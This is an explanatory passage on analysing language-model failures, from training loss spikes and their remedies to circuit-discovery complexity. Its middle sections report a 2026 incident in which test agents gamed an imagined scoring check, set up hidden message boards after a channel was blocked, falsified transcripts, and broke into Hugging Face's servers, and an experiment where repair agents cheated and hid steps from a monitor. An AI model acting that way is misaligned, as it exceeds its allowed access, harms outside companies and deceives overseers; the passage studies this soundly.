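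Most spikes are shorter and do little harm. But *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-weight model Ling, warns that long ones can lower benchmark scores almost to the level of guessing. In Marin, an open project that trained a model with 32 billion weights, the loss did not return to its earlier level after one spike. Engineers can undo the damage by rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, but they lose the training since then. The developers of K2-Horizon rolled back their largest model 40 times, usually after a spike. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, nearly 1% of the model's pre-training.

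### Restarting PaLM

*COPUS* (2026) reports that PaLM, a 540-billion-weight language model from Google (2022), had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. According to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), by Igor Molybog and colleagues, a spike did not come back when the engineers restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped some 200 to 500 batches, including those the model had seen just before and during the spike.

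The obvious suspect was the skipped text, so the engineers fed it to the model again later in the run. It caused no spike.

| State of training | Batches | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the spike | Original | Yes |
| Shortly before the spike | Later ones | No |
| A different point in the run | Original | No |

A spike required both particular batches and a particular state of the model. The overcharge in the checkout program also requires two things, a basket of ten items and the faulty line, but the engineer can tell from the shop's rule that the line is wrong. There is no such rule for which weights PaLM should have had at that step, or which text it should have read.

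Other training runs support this conclusion. The K2-Horizon developers trained a 7-billion-weight model and a 32-billion-weight model on the same batches in the same order. The smaller model had 509 spikes and the larger one had 105, including spikes in stretches of training they later discarded. The data can't explain this difference. Model size may not explain it either, because the models also had different learning rates, which scale the size of each update.

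Some texts are more likely than others to cause spikes, however. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on the open OLMo 2 models, found many long repeated sequences in the batches where spikes occurred. The same sequence could cause a spike in one data order but not after reshuffling, or in a larger model but not a smaller one. Removing documents that repeated a short passage 32 times or more made spikes less frequent but did not eliminate them. The clearest evidence that the data can cause spikes comes from the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which traces two spikes at the very start of training to abnormally repetitive text, such as one token repeated throughout.

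Ling's developers used a remedy consistent with the PaLM result. When their program detects a spike, it cancels the update and mixes the batch's data randomly into later batches. The model still learns from the text, but after its weights have changed.

Restarting doesn't always work the first time. Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model jumped to about 18. The engineers resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, but of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked again within a few steps. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but more spikes followed. Around step 200,520, the engineers restarted the run more than 40 times from the same checkpoint before solving the problem by going back to an earlier one. The later checkpoints had probably saved a state that was close to failing. The engineers had to find out by trial how far back to go.

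Even so, the procedure is a fairly reliable repair, and PaLM's engineers could use it without knowing why the combination was harmful. The program measures the failure at every step and has saved the weights from before the failure began. Engineers who repair deployed models without knowing the cause rarely have such a clear measure of success.

### Why a step can be too large

A simple model of training shows how the same update rule can reduce the loss for a long time and then suddenly increase it. Suppose that the loss depends on a single weight w and equals ½hw², where h is the curvature, or steepness of the valley. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent gives

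new w = w − ηhw = (1 − ηh) · w

If η is 0.1 and h is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so the weight jumps across the minimum but lands closer to it. If h rises to 25, the factor is −1.5, so the weight lands further away each time and the loss grows by a factor of 2.25 per step. The loss grows like this whenever ηh is greater than 2.

With more than one weight, the curvature can change as the weights change. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares a spike to a ball bouncing between the walls of a channel that is steep at one end and gentle at the other. The bouncing carries the ball towards the gentle end, where it settles. In a numerical example, the loss rises tenfold within two steps and then recovers, as in many short spikes. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) summarises experiments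 in which training kept increasing the curvature until the steps were too large for it. A spike then moved the weights to a flatter region.

The optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into updates, can also produce a step that is too large. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's gradient g by the square root of a running average v of past squared gradients:

new v = β₂ · old v + (1 − β₂) · g²

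step = η · g / √v

This leaves out the averaging that Adam also applies to g. Suppose the gradient has long been 0.01 and suddenly becomes 1. If β₂ is 0.999, the average of g² has barely reacted, and the step is about 30 times its usual size. If β₂ is 0.95, that average adjusts faster, and the step is about 4.5 times its usual size.

There is good evidence that such delays cause some spikes. *COPUS* attributes spikes that follow an increase in batch size to this delay, because the learning rate goes up while the running average still reflects the old gradients. Marin's engineers noticed that unusually large updates always preceded their spikes. Wortsman and colleagues cite several studies in which lowering β₂ removed spikes. But K2-Horizon's developers used a β₂ of 0.95 throughout and still had hundreds of spikes, so lowering β₂ is not a complete cure. They suspect that spikes continued late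 into training because they kept the learning rate at its peak. For a group of chemistry models, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that a much lower learning rate prevented spikes, but training was slower and ended with a higher loss.

Both mechanisms would explain the result of PaLM's test, since the effect of a batch depends on the curvature and the running averages at the time. This is an inference from other models, and PaLM used a different optimiser. Molybog and colleagues caution that a spike reproduced in a small model may not have the same cause or remedy as one in a large model.

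### Reproducing an instability in small models

Wortsman and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to overcome the problem of scale for two known instabilities. They studied slow divergence, in which the loss climbs and training fails, and not short spikes. Their main case involved the attention scores, which researchers also call attention logits. For a query q and a key k, the score is

score = q · k / √d

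where d is the number of entries in each vector. Earlier researchers had seen training fail when these scores became very large in a vision model with 22 billion weights.

The attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it rises quickly as they grow. If the only two available tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the softmax gives the first 73% of the attention. If the queries and keys both triple in size, the scores become 18 and 9, and the first token gets 99.99%, so the head takes almost no information from the other.

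Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the failure in small models by raising the learning rate. Without a fix, larger models failed at lower learning rates, which explains why engineers first saw the problem in large models. A fix from the large vision model also worked in the small ones. It rescales every query and key to a standard size before computing the score, and it allowed a model with 1.2 billion weights to train at a learning rate of 0.3, about the highest the team tried.

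They then used the small models to predict a failure in a larger one. Every run whose largest attention score exceeded 10,000 had diverged. A curve fitted to the smaller models suggested that a model with 4.8 billion weights would exceed that score at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model, and it diverged, with a largest score close to the predicted value. They also imposed different score levels on a network with 10 million weights to test whether high scores could themselves harm a network. Its loss got worse at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it did worse than a model with no attention or MLP blocks at all.

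This is much stronger evidence than a successful restart, because the explanation predicted a new case and held up under a direct intervention. Researchers could also find the cause without knowing what any single weight means, because it is the overall size of a head's queries and keys, which a program can measure in a model of any size. There is no such simple measure for why a model names the wrong city.

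The second instability affected the output logits, which drifted to very negative values late in training. PaLM's developers had already proposed a small penalty to prevent this drift, and it worked in the small models too.

### Capping attention scores in Kimi K2

The problem returned when developers adopted Muon, an optimiser with which models learn more from the same amount of text than they do with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on a model with about a trillion weights (unrelated to K2-Horizon), describes a test on a model with 53 billion weights. With plain Muon, the smaller model's attention scores soon exceeded 1,000. In the developers' experience, scores this high usually lead to spikes and sometimes to divergence.

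Neither existing remedy suited them. Capping the scores after computing them leaves the queries and keys free to keep growing. Rescaling every key was impractical because Kimi K2 saves memory by never computing its keys in full when it generates text. The developers therefore shrink the weights that produce them, a method they call QK-Clip. After each update, the program takes the largest score S that a head produced on the current batch and compares it with a threshold τ:

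γ = min(1, τ / S)

new W_Q = √γ · W_Q

new W_K = √γ · W_K

W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. For example, if S is 400 and the threshold τ is 100, γ is 0.25 and the program halves both matrices, so the same input would then give a score of 100. If S is below the threshold, γ is 1 and the matrices stay the same. Kimi K2's heads share part of their keys, so the program leaves that part alone and multiplies the corresponding part of the query by the full γ.

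With the threshold for attention scores at 100, 12.7% of the heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did after that. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The comparison without clipping comes from a smaller model, so it's impossible to say how many spikes the method prevented. In a separate test on a small model, clipping with a threshold of 30 had almost no effect on the loss.

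*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) compares two remedies under more controlled conditions, for a related collapse that occurs when training uses low-precision numbers. Both remedies were applied at the same warning signal. Limiting the queries and keys restored both training runs, which ended with losses of about 3.7, while adjusting the calculation inside the softmax failed in both, with losses of 6.45 and 8.07. A cap on the scores worked only if it also reduced the gradients that reached the queries and keys. This supports the idea that engineers need to control the growth of the queries and keys themselves.

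A high score doesn't always indicate a problem. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works normally. The scores stayed nearly constant during further training, so clipping was unnecessary. It is unclear why Muon makes the scores grow. Kimi K2's developers hypothesize that Muon's updates are more likely to reinforce directions that are already strong, because Muon strengthens more directions of a matrix at once than Adam does.

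### DeepSeek-V4's unexplained remedies

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes loss spikes that kept returning after rollbacks. The larger of DeepSeek's two new models has 1.6 trillion weights and is a mixture of experts. Most of its MLP weights belong to separate small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The spikes consistently coincided with extreme activations in the expert layers, and the router seemed to make the activations worse.

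The developers found two remedies. The first, Anticipatory Routing, uses the current weights θₜ to process the text but slightly older ones to choose the experts:

experts at step t = choice made with the weights from step t − Δt

The delay is meant to stop the router and the rest of the network from reinforcing each other's extremes. The program turns it on only after a spike, together with a short rollback, and later returns to normal training. The delay adds about 20% to the training time while it is active.

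The second remedy limits the activations directly. Each neuron in an expert multiplies two numbers, so two large values can produce a much larger one. The program kept one number between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10. If the numbers were 50 and 40, for example, these limits would reduce their product from 2,000 to 100.

DeepSeek reports that both remedies stabilised training without reducing the models' performance, but says that fully explaining why they work in theory remains an open question. Because the same runs used both remedies, we can't tell from those runs how much each contributed. Researchers could test the delay and the limits separately in a small model that reliably developed the same extreme activations, much as Wortsman and colleagues did with attention scores.

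## The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 and failure analysis from behaviour

A training program already computes the loss, so a loss spike is visible immediately. No comparable measurement existed when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so investigators had to reconstruct the failure from what the models had written and done.

The models were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran them as agents, so each model could issue commands to a computer, read the results and carry on, in some cases for days. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended every agent to work alone, without internet access. But many agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI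 models and datasets. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July.

### What the investigators read and counted

OpenAI let two employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at its offices examining the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents left on an improvised message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its reasoning text, the notes that a model writes for itself before it acts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

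METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended for release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The proportion of 700 out of 1,200 doesn't measure how often an agent working alone would attack a company, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the 700 influenced one another. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved until one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, after which the figure rose to over 90%.

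To check how complete the transcripts were, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30% of the activity. METR discovered in the larger set that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained clear cases, all of them small tests.

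Three people couldn't read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. METR says these AI readers were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a graph, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they read. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account. Even without errors, the counts depended on the criteria. Under a strict classifier, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with transcripts, while looser classifiers put the figure at about 50%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents that do safety research. Their mistakes tend to be those human reviewers are least likely to catch, and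 agents with the same weights may all make the same mistake.

None of these findings is based on the models' weights or activations. METR could not run the research model again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR therefore could not start by reproducing the failure, as the engineer who debugged the checkout program did.

### Inferring a motive from reasoning text

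Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified flaw offers no way to attack the software. Agents given these tasks soon worked out how to produce the right final answer without an attack. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so an agent that just submitted the answer would have passed.

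According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of attempts to deceive this imagined check. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents did.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
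| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons, so the small gap between 97 and 89 doesn't show which mattered more. When the AI reader had to pick one main reason per agent, it picked understanding the scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR therefore writes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scoring program. It had no time to inspect the labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The sample also leaves out the agents that started the attack earlier that morning. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, describing the agents as trying to cheat by finding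 them online.

The transcripts give clearer evidence against another possible explanation, that the agents misunderstood their instructions. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but very few changed course because of it. One justified going on by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

An experiment could have tested METR's account of the motive by giving two groups of agents the same tasks and telling one group, truthfully, that the program checks only the final answer. If the imagined check caused the attack, that group should rarely attack anyone. METR couldn't run this experiment because it didn't have the research model, so its account remains an interpretation of what the agents wrote.

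### Which tasks and rewards led to the failure

The agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR argues that outside investigators should be able to ask whether misbehaviour came from particular reinforcement learning runs and whether the developer's fixes address the root causes. It acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

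OpenAI investigated the training much as it had done with the goblins, by searching old records of the reasoning text and actions in millions of training and evaluation runs. In one run, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the copy earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common.

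The behaviour increased while training was rewarding it, which suggests a root cause in the reward signal. As with the goblins, OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

OpenAI also identified the conditions under which the failure was most likely. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. For a single task, the ratio is

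unsolved / other = (93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Agents that OpenAI had allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. These are useful findings for anyone who wants to prevent a repetition, since an engineer can remove broken tasks and limit the length of a run without knowing anything about the weights.

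### Turning failures into a test

The same kind of analysis works for more ordinary failures, as long as people can recognise them in a model's output. Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes promises refunds that the shop doesn't give. An engineer collects bad conversations from complaints and from a random sample of all conversations, because complaints alone would miss customers who never noticed the mistake. She then groups the bad conversations by what went wrong. Out of 40, perhaps 25 contain a false promise of a refund, and in most of these the customer had claimed that an employee had already agreed to it.

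That claim may be the trigger. To find out, she removes only the claim from conversations that went wrong, and adds it to conversations that went well. If the false promises stop in the first group and appear in the second, she can describe the failure mode as the chatbot promising a refund when a customer says that an employee has agreed to one. She then writes several hundred new conversations that fit the description, and others that come close to it, such as one in which the customer mentions an employee but doesn't ask for money. She uses the share of the new conversations that contain false promises to estimate the failure rate.

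She can now try a remedy, such as a new instruction, a filter or further training. She then tests it on conversations she did not use to develop it and checks for side effects, such as the chatbot denying refunds to customers entitled to them. She can do all this without learning why the claim works on the model.

OpenAI did something similar after the break-in. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's products could cut this rate by more than 99%. Like the ban on goblins in Codex, this setup leaves the weights unchanged. OpenAI gives no figure for how many legitimate tasks the model still solved with it.

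OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before they take effect. This reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run from the incident that OpenAI tested it on. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened, and the reviewer may do worse on the next incident.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose that after the remedy the chatbot makes no false promise in 3,000 test conversations. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is

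P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The usual upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.0998%, or about one in a thousand. If the true failure rate were higher, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a million uses |
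|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could also be zero. But after 3,000 tests without a failure, a company still can't rule out a thousand failures in a million conversations with its model. Each tenfold reduction in the upper limit on the failure rate requires ten times as many tests.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the engineer ran 30 different conversations 100 times each, she has 3,000 results. But if the failure depends entirely on the wording, she has tested only 30 wordings, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. The agents on the message board were not independent either, since one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

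Small tests also often can't show whether a fix has worked. If the chatbot fails 5 times in 100 conversations before the change and once in 100 afterwards, the failure rate seems to have dropped by 80%. But even if the change had no effect, chance alone would put at most one of the six failures in the second hundred about 11% of the time. A drop from 50 failures in 1,000 conversations to 10 in 1,000 would be too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

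### AI agents that repair ten failures

Once a test can score a failure automatically, an AI agent can search for a fix. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) gave an early example, an agent that reduced problems such as sycophancy and political bias with little human work. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described a larger experiment on ten failures, carried out mainly at Anthropic.

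For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained a small target model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to generate training data with a stronger model.

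The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved, like the rewrite score for edited facts. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method achieved 80%, 80% and 10% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 57%, but the geometric mean would be 40%.

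| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States what it has privately treated as false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Fulfils disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape the answer | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
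| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

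For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model both on the benchmarks the agents had worked on and on a benchmark they knew nothing about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations of up to five turns, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. However, the results of training against a single benchmark did not generalise.

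The test for side effects was less demanding. Chen and colleagues rejected a method for damaging general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original's. For example, a hypothetical drop from 60% to 55% would pass if each score had a margin of three points, because the intervals 57–63% and 52–58% overlap.

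Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a human result of 20%. But the human researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

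The agents sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4%, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the monitor.

The experiment did not require anyone to find out why the models failed. An agent had to explain the motivation for its method before training, but the score depended only on the trained model's behaviour, so a method based on a mistaken theory could win. The result for sycophancy was low, perhaps because the agents missed a better method, or perhaps because a model with 2 billion weights often can't tell that the user is wrong. An engineer who knew the cause would know whether to keep looking for a better method.

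### Adding evidence from inside the model

Developers sometimes supplement transcripts with readings of a model's activations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) recounts an example from one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which the company describes its tests of new models. An agent cheated on a task, then widened the confidence interval around its answer so that the result would "look plausible" to human reviewers. The card supported this account with interpretability evidence.

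A wide confidence interval looks like ordinary caution, so the action alone would not have seemed suspicious. Here the reasoning text revealed its purpose. Internal evidence would be most useful when the text doesn't reveal the purpose, provided that researchers already have a direction that reliably represents concealment. The "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o was similarly useful as an early warning, but researchers can only monitor directions they have thought to look for.

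### Failures that behavioural tests can miss

Shortly before the break-in, OpenAI closed one channel that agents were using to communicate, but the agents still tended to look for others. They had been leaving one another notes during training since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. It blocked the route they had used and replaced the service, deleting their messages in the process. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board by another route.

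A test can also miss a failure because it never creates the conditions that trigger it. OpenAI attributes the break-in to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. Suppose a failure needs three conditions at once, and each occurs independently in one test out of 20. All three then occur together in one test out of 8,000, so there is about a 69% chance that none of 3,000 tests includes all three.

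Running more tests doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The ExploitGym agents plainly treated their situation as an evaluation, since they wrote at length about how the program would score them. A hypothetical model might fail once in 10,000 uses when it recognises a test and once in 100 otherwise. If it recognised all 3,000 tests, it would probably pass them all, then fail about 10,000 times in a million ordinary uses. The calculation above would still put the limit on its failure rate at 0.1%, because it applies only to test conditions.

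Reasoning text has a related weakness, because it is part of the model's output and may not mention everything that the computation behind an action depends on. The agents in the break-in wrote openly about deceiving the scoring program, and METR found no sign that they tried to manipulate their reasoning text. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on this text. If a developer did penalise suspicious reasoning, a model might learn to leave it out and act the same way. OpenAI now relies more heavily on programs that read reasoning text, which work only if agents write down what they are doing. It says that its current program would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

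Repairs can make failures harder to detect in much the same way. If 10% of a model's runs involve cheating and a detector catches nine out of ten of these, the measured rate is 9%. Training against the detector might reduce that rate to zero while the cheating it can't recognise continues in at least 1% of runs. Some of the models repaired after harmful fine-tuning also kept hidden failures of this kind.

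### Acting before the cause is known

Defenders of failure analysis from behaviour reply that other fields do the same when they have to. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces inflammation. They knew which complaints it relieved, at what dose, and which patients it harmed. A controlled trial can establish that a drug works without explaining why, because patients are assigned at random and the two groups are otherwise alike. Testing a model with and without a remedy follows the same logic.

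One weakness of the comparison with aspirin is that developers replace their models every few months, and a failure rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor. Doctors could rely on decades of experience with aspirin because the drug and the human body stayed the same.

In aviation, authorities can ground an aircraft before anyone has explained a crash. Air-accident investigators also have far more access than METR had at OpenAI. OpenAI set the limits of METR's inquiry and could remove non-public information from the published text. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called for the same access that US air-accident investigators get.

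The history of the Comet, the first jet airliner, supports both sides. After one broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, the airline grounded its fleet. Engineers could not find the cause, so they modified the aircraft to guard against every fault they considered likely, and flights resumed in March. Two weeks later, a second Comet broke up and the authorities grounded the type again. Investigators then put a complete fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue, which none of the modifications had addressed.

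## Why the search for a cause grows out of reach with size

One way to search for the cause of a language model's failure would be to change its weights one at a time, rerunning the failing prompt after each change, until the failure disappeared. If the model had 7 billion weights and each test took 10 milliseconds, trying every weight once would take 70 million seconds, or about 2.2 years.

A large company could still finish in under a day by running a thousand graphics cards in parallel. But some failures may disappear only when two or more weights change together, and n weights form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

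| What the engineer changes | Number of tests | Time at 10 milliseconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Every single weight | 7 × 10⁹ | 2.2 years |
| Every pair | 2.45 × 10¹⁹ | 7.8 billion years |
| Every group of three | 5.7 × 10²⁸ | 18 billion billion years |

A thousand cards would still need 7.8 million years to test every pair of weights. A model with 70 billion weights has 100 times as many pairs, and each test takes roughly ten times as much computation. These estimates are low because they include only one new value per weight and no time to check for side effects.

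Pairs of components matter because networks contain backups. Suppose two components each send a signal of 1, and a later component outputs their sum, capped at 1. Removing either signal leaves the output at 1, so an engineer who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both reduces the output to 0.

### Faster searches and what they miss

Backpropagation can replace most of the single tests. One run forwards and one backwards give the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and the engineer can then estimate the effect of any small change:

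estimated effect = size of the change × slope

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar method for activations called edge attribution patching. The method estimates the effect of patching each activation and ranks the activations by that estimate, so the experimenter doesn't have to patch them one by one.

The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. In the example with two signals, the sum is 2 and the limit is 1, so a small change to either signal has no effect. Both slopes are zero, and the method misses both components. To estimate how two weights act together, the engineer would need the curvature for every pair of weights. These values form the Hessian, which is too large to store for a large model.

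Another way to save time is to test units larger than single weights. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They treated each attention head and MLP block as one component and tested the connections between components, called edges. The largest model has 80,581 edges. At 10 milliseconds per test, testing every edge individually would take about 13 minutes, and testing every pair would take about a year.

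The number of edges depends on how many components a model has. A Pythia model with 1 billion weights has only 10,009 edges because it has fewer layers and heads, but each head is twice as wide. A single head in the largest model contains about a million weights, and testing every pair of them would take more than 150 years. Finding the right head narrows the search considerably, but it doesn't identify the weights responsible.

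Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, a program for automated circuit discovery that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the signal with the one from an altered prompt, and it removes the edge for good if

KL(output of the full model ‖ output of the remaining circuit) < τ

The KL divergence on the left measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The researchers choose the threshold τ, and a higher τ gives a smaller but less accurate circuit.

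They also tried a gradient-based method, EAP-IG, on the same task. In the three largest models, its circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. The researchers note that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the top-ranked edges may not connect to each other. In a separate benchmark, however, a version of EAP-IG did best on average.

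ACDC is slower, and took Bayat Makou and colleagues about 736 GPU-hours, or a month on one graphics card, for models that are small by current standards. It also decides about one edge at a time, so it can miss a smaller circuit that required different choices earlier in the search. Comparing every possible circuit is infeasible, because 80,581 edges have 2^80,581 subsets, a number with more than 24,000 digits. A better method might find the smallest circuit without trying them all, and computer scientists can study whether such a method can exist.

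### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied it to circuits made of single neurons in an MLP. One of the problems they define is this:

Given: an MLP M, an input x and a whole number u

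Find: a circuit C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or report that there is none

Here C(x) is the network's output on x when only the neurons in C are active. A program can check a proposed circuit by running it once. But Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many in timetabling and packing. Researchers have looked for such a method for over 50 years, and most believe none exists.

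The time known methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For example, if a method takes one second for 30 neurons and its running time doubles with each additional neuron, it will take about 35,000 years for 70 neurons.

The problem stays hard even for networks with few layers. Assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, no fast method can guarantee even a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues also studied a question closer to debugging, whether switching off a few neurons would change the output on a given input. This question is just as hard, even though a change to another wrong answer would count.

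| Question about an MLP | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Are some u neurons enough to give the same output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Are some u neurons enough on every possible input? | Probably harder still |
| Can switching off at most u neurons change the output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Does the output on one input survive the loss of any k neurons from a given set? | Hard in general, manageable for a small set |
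| Which neurons respond to every input in one group and none in another? | Fast |
| Which neurons are enough on one input, if only one of them has to be indispensable? | Fast |

A program can answer the question about losing k neurons by trying every combination if the given set is small. A set of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, which would take about three hours to test at 10 milliseconds each. A set of 60 would take 365 million years.

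The circuit in the last row is called quasi-minimal, and a program can find one by repeated halving. It puts the neurons in any order and removes the first half. If the output stays the same, the program removes half of the rest; if not, it puts back half of those it removed. It continues until removing one more neuron changes the output. Even with 7 billion components, this takes only 33 tests. But if the first neuron in the order is indispensable, the program returns the entire network.

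Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits than minimal ones. This would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

Even the word "minimal" can mislead. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It has six components, and its output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

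v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

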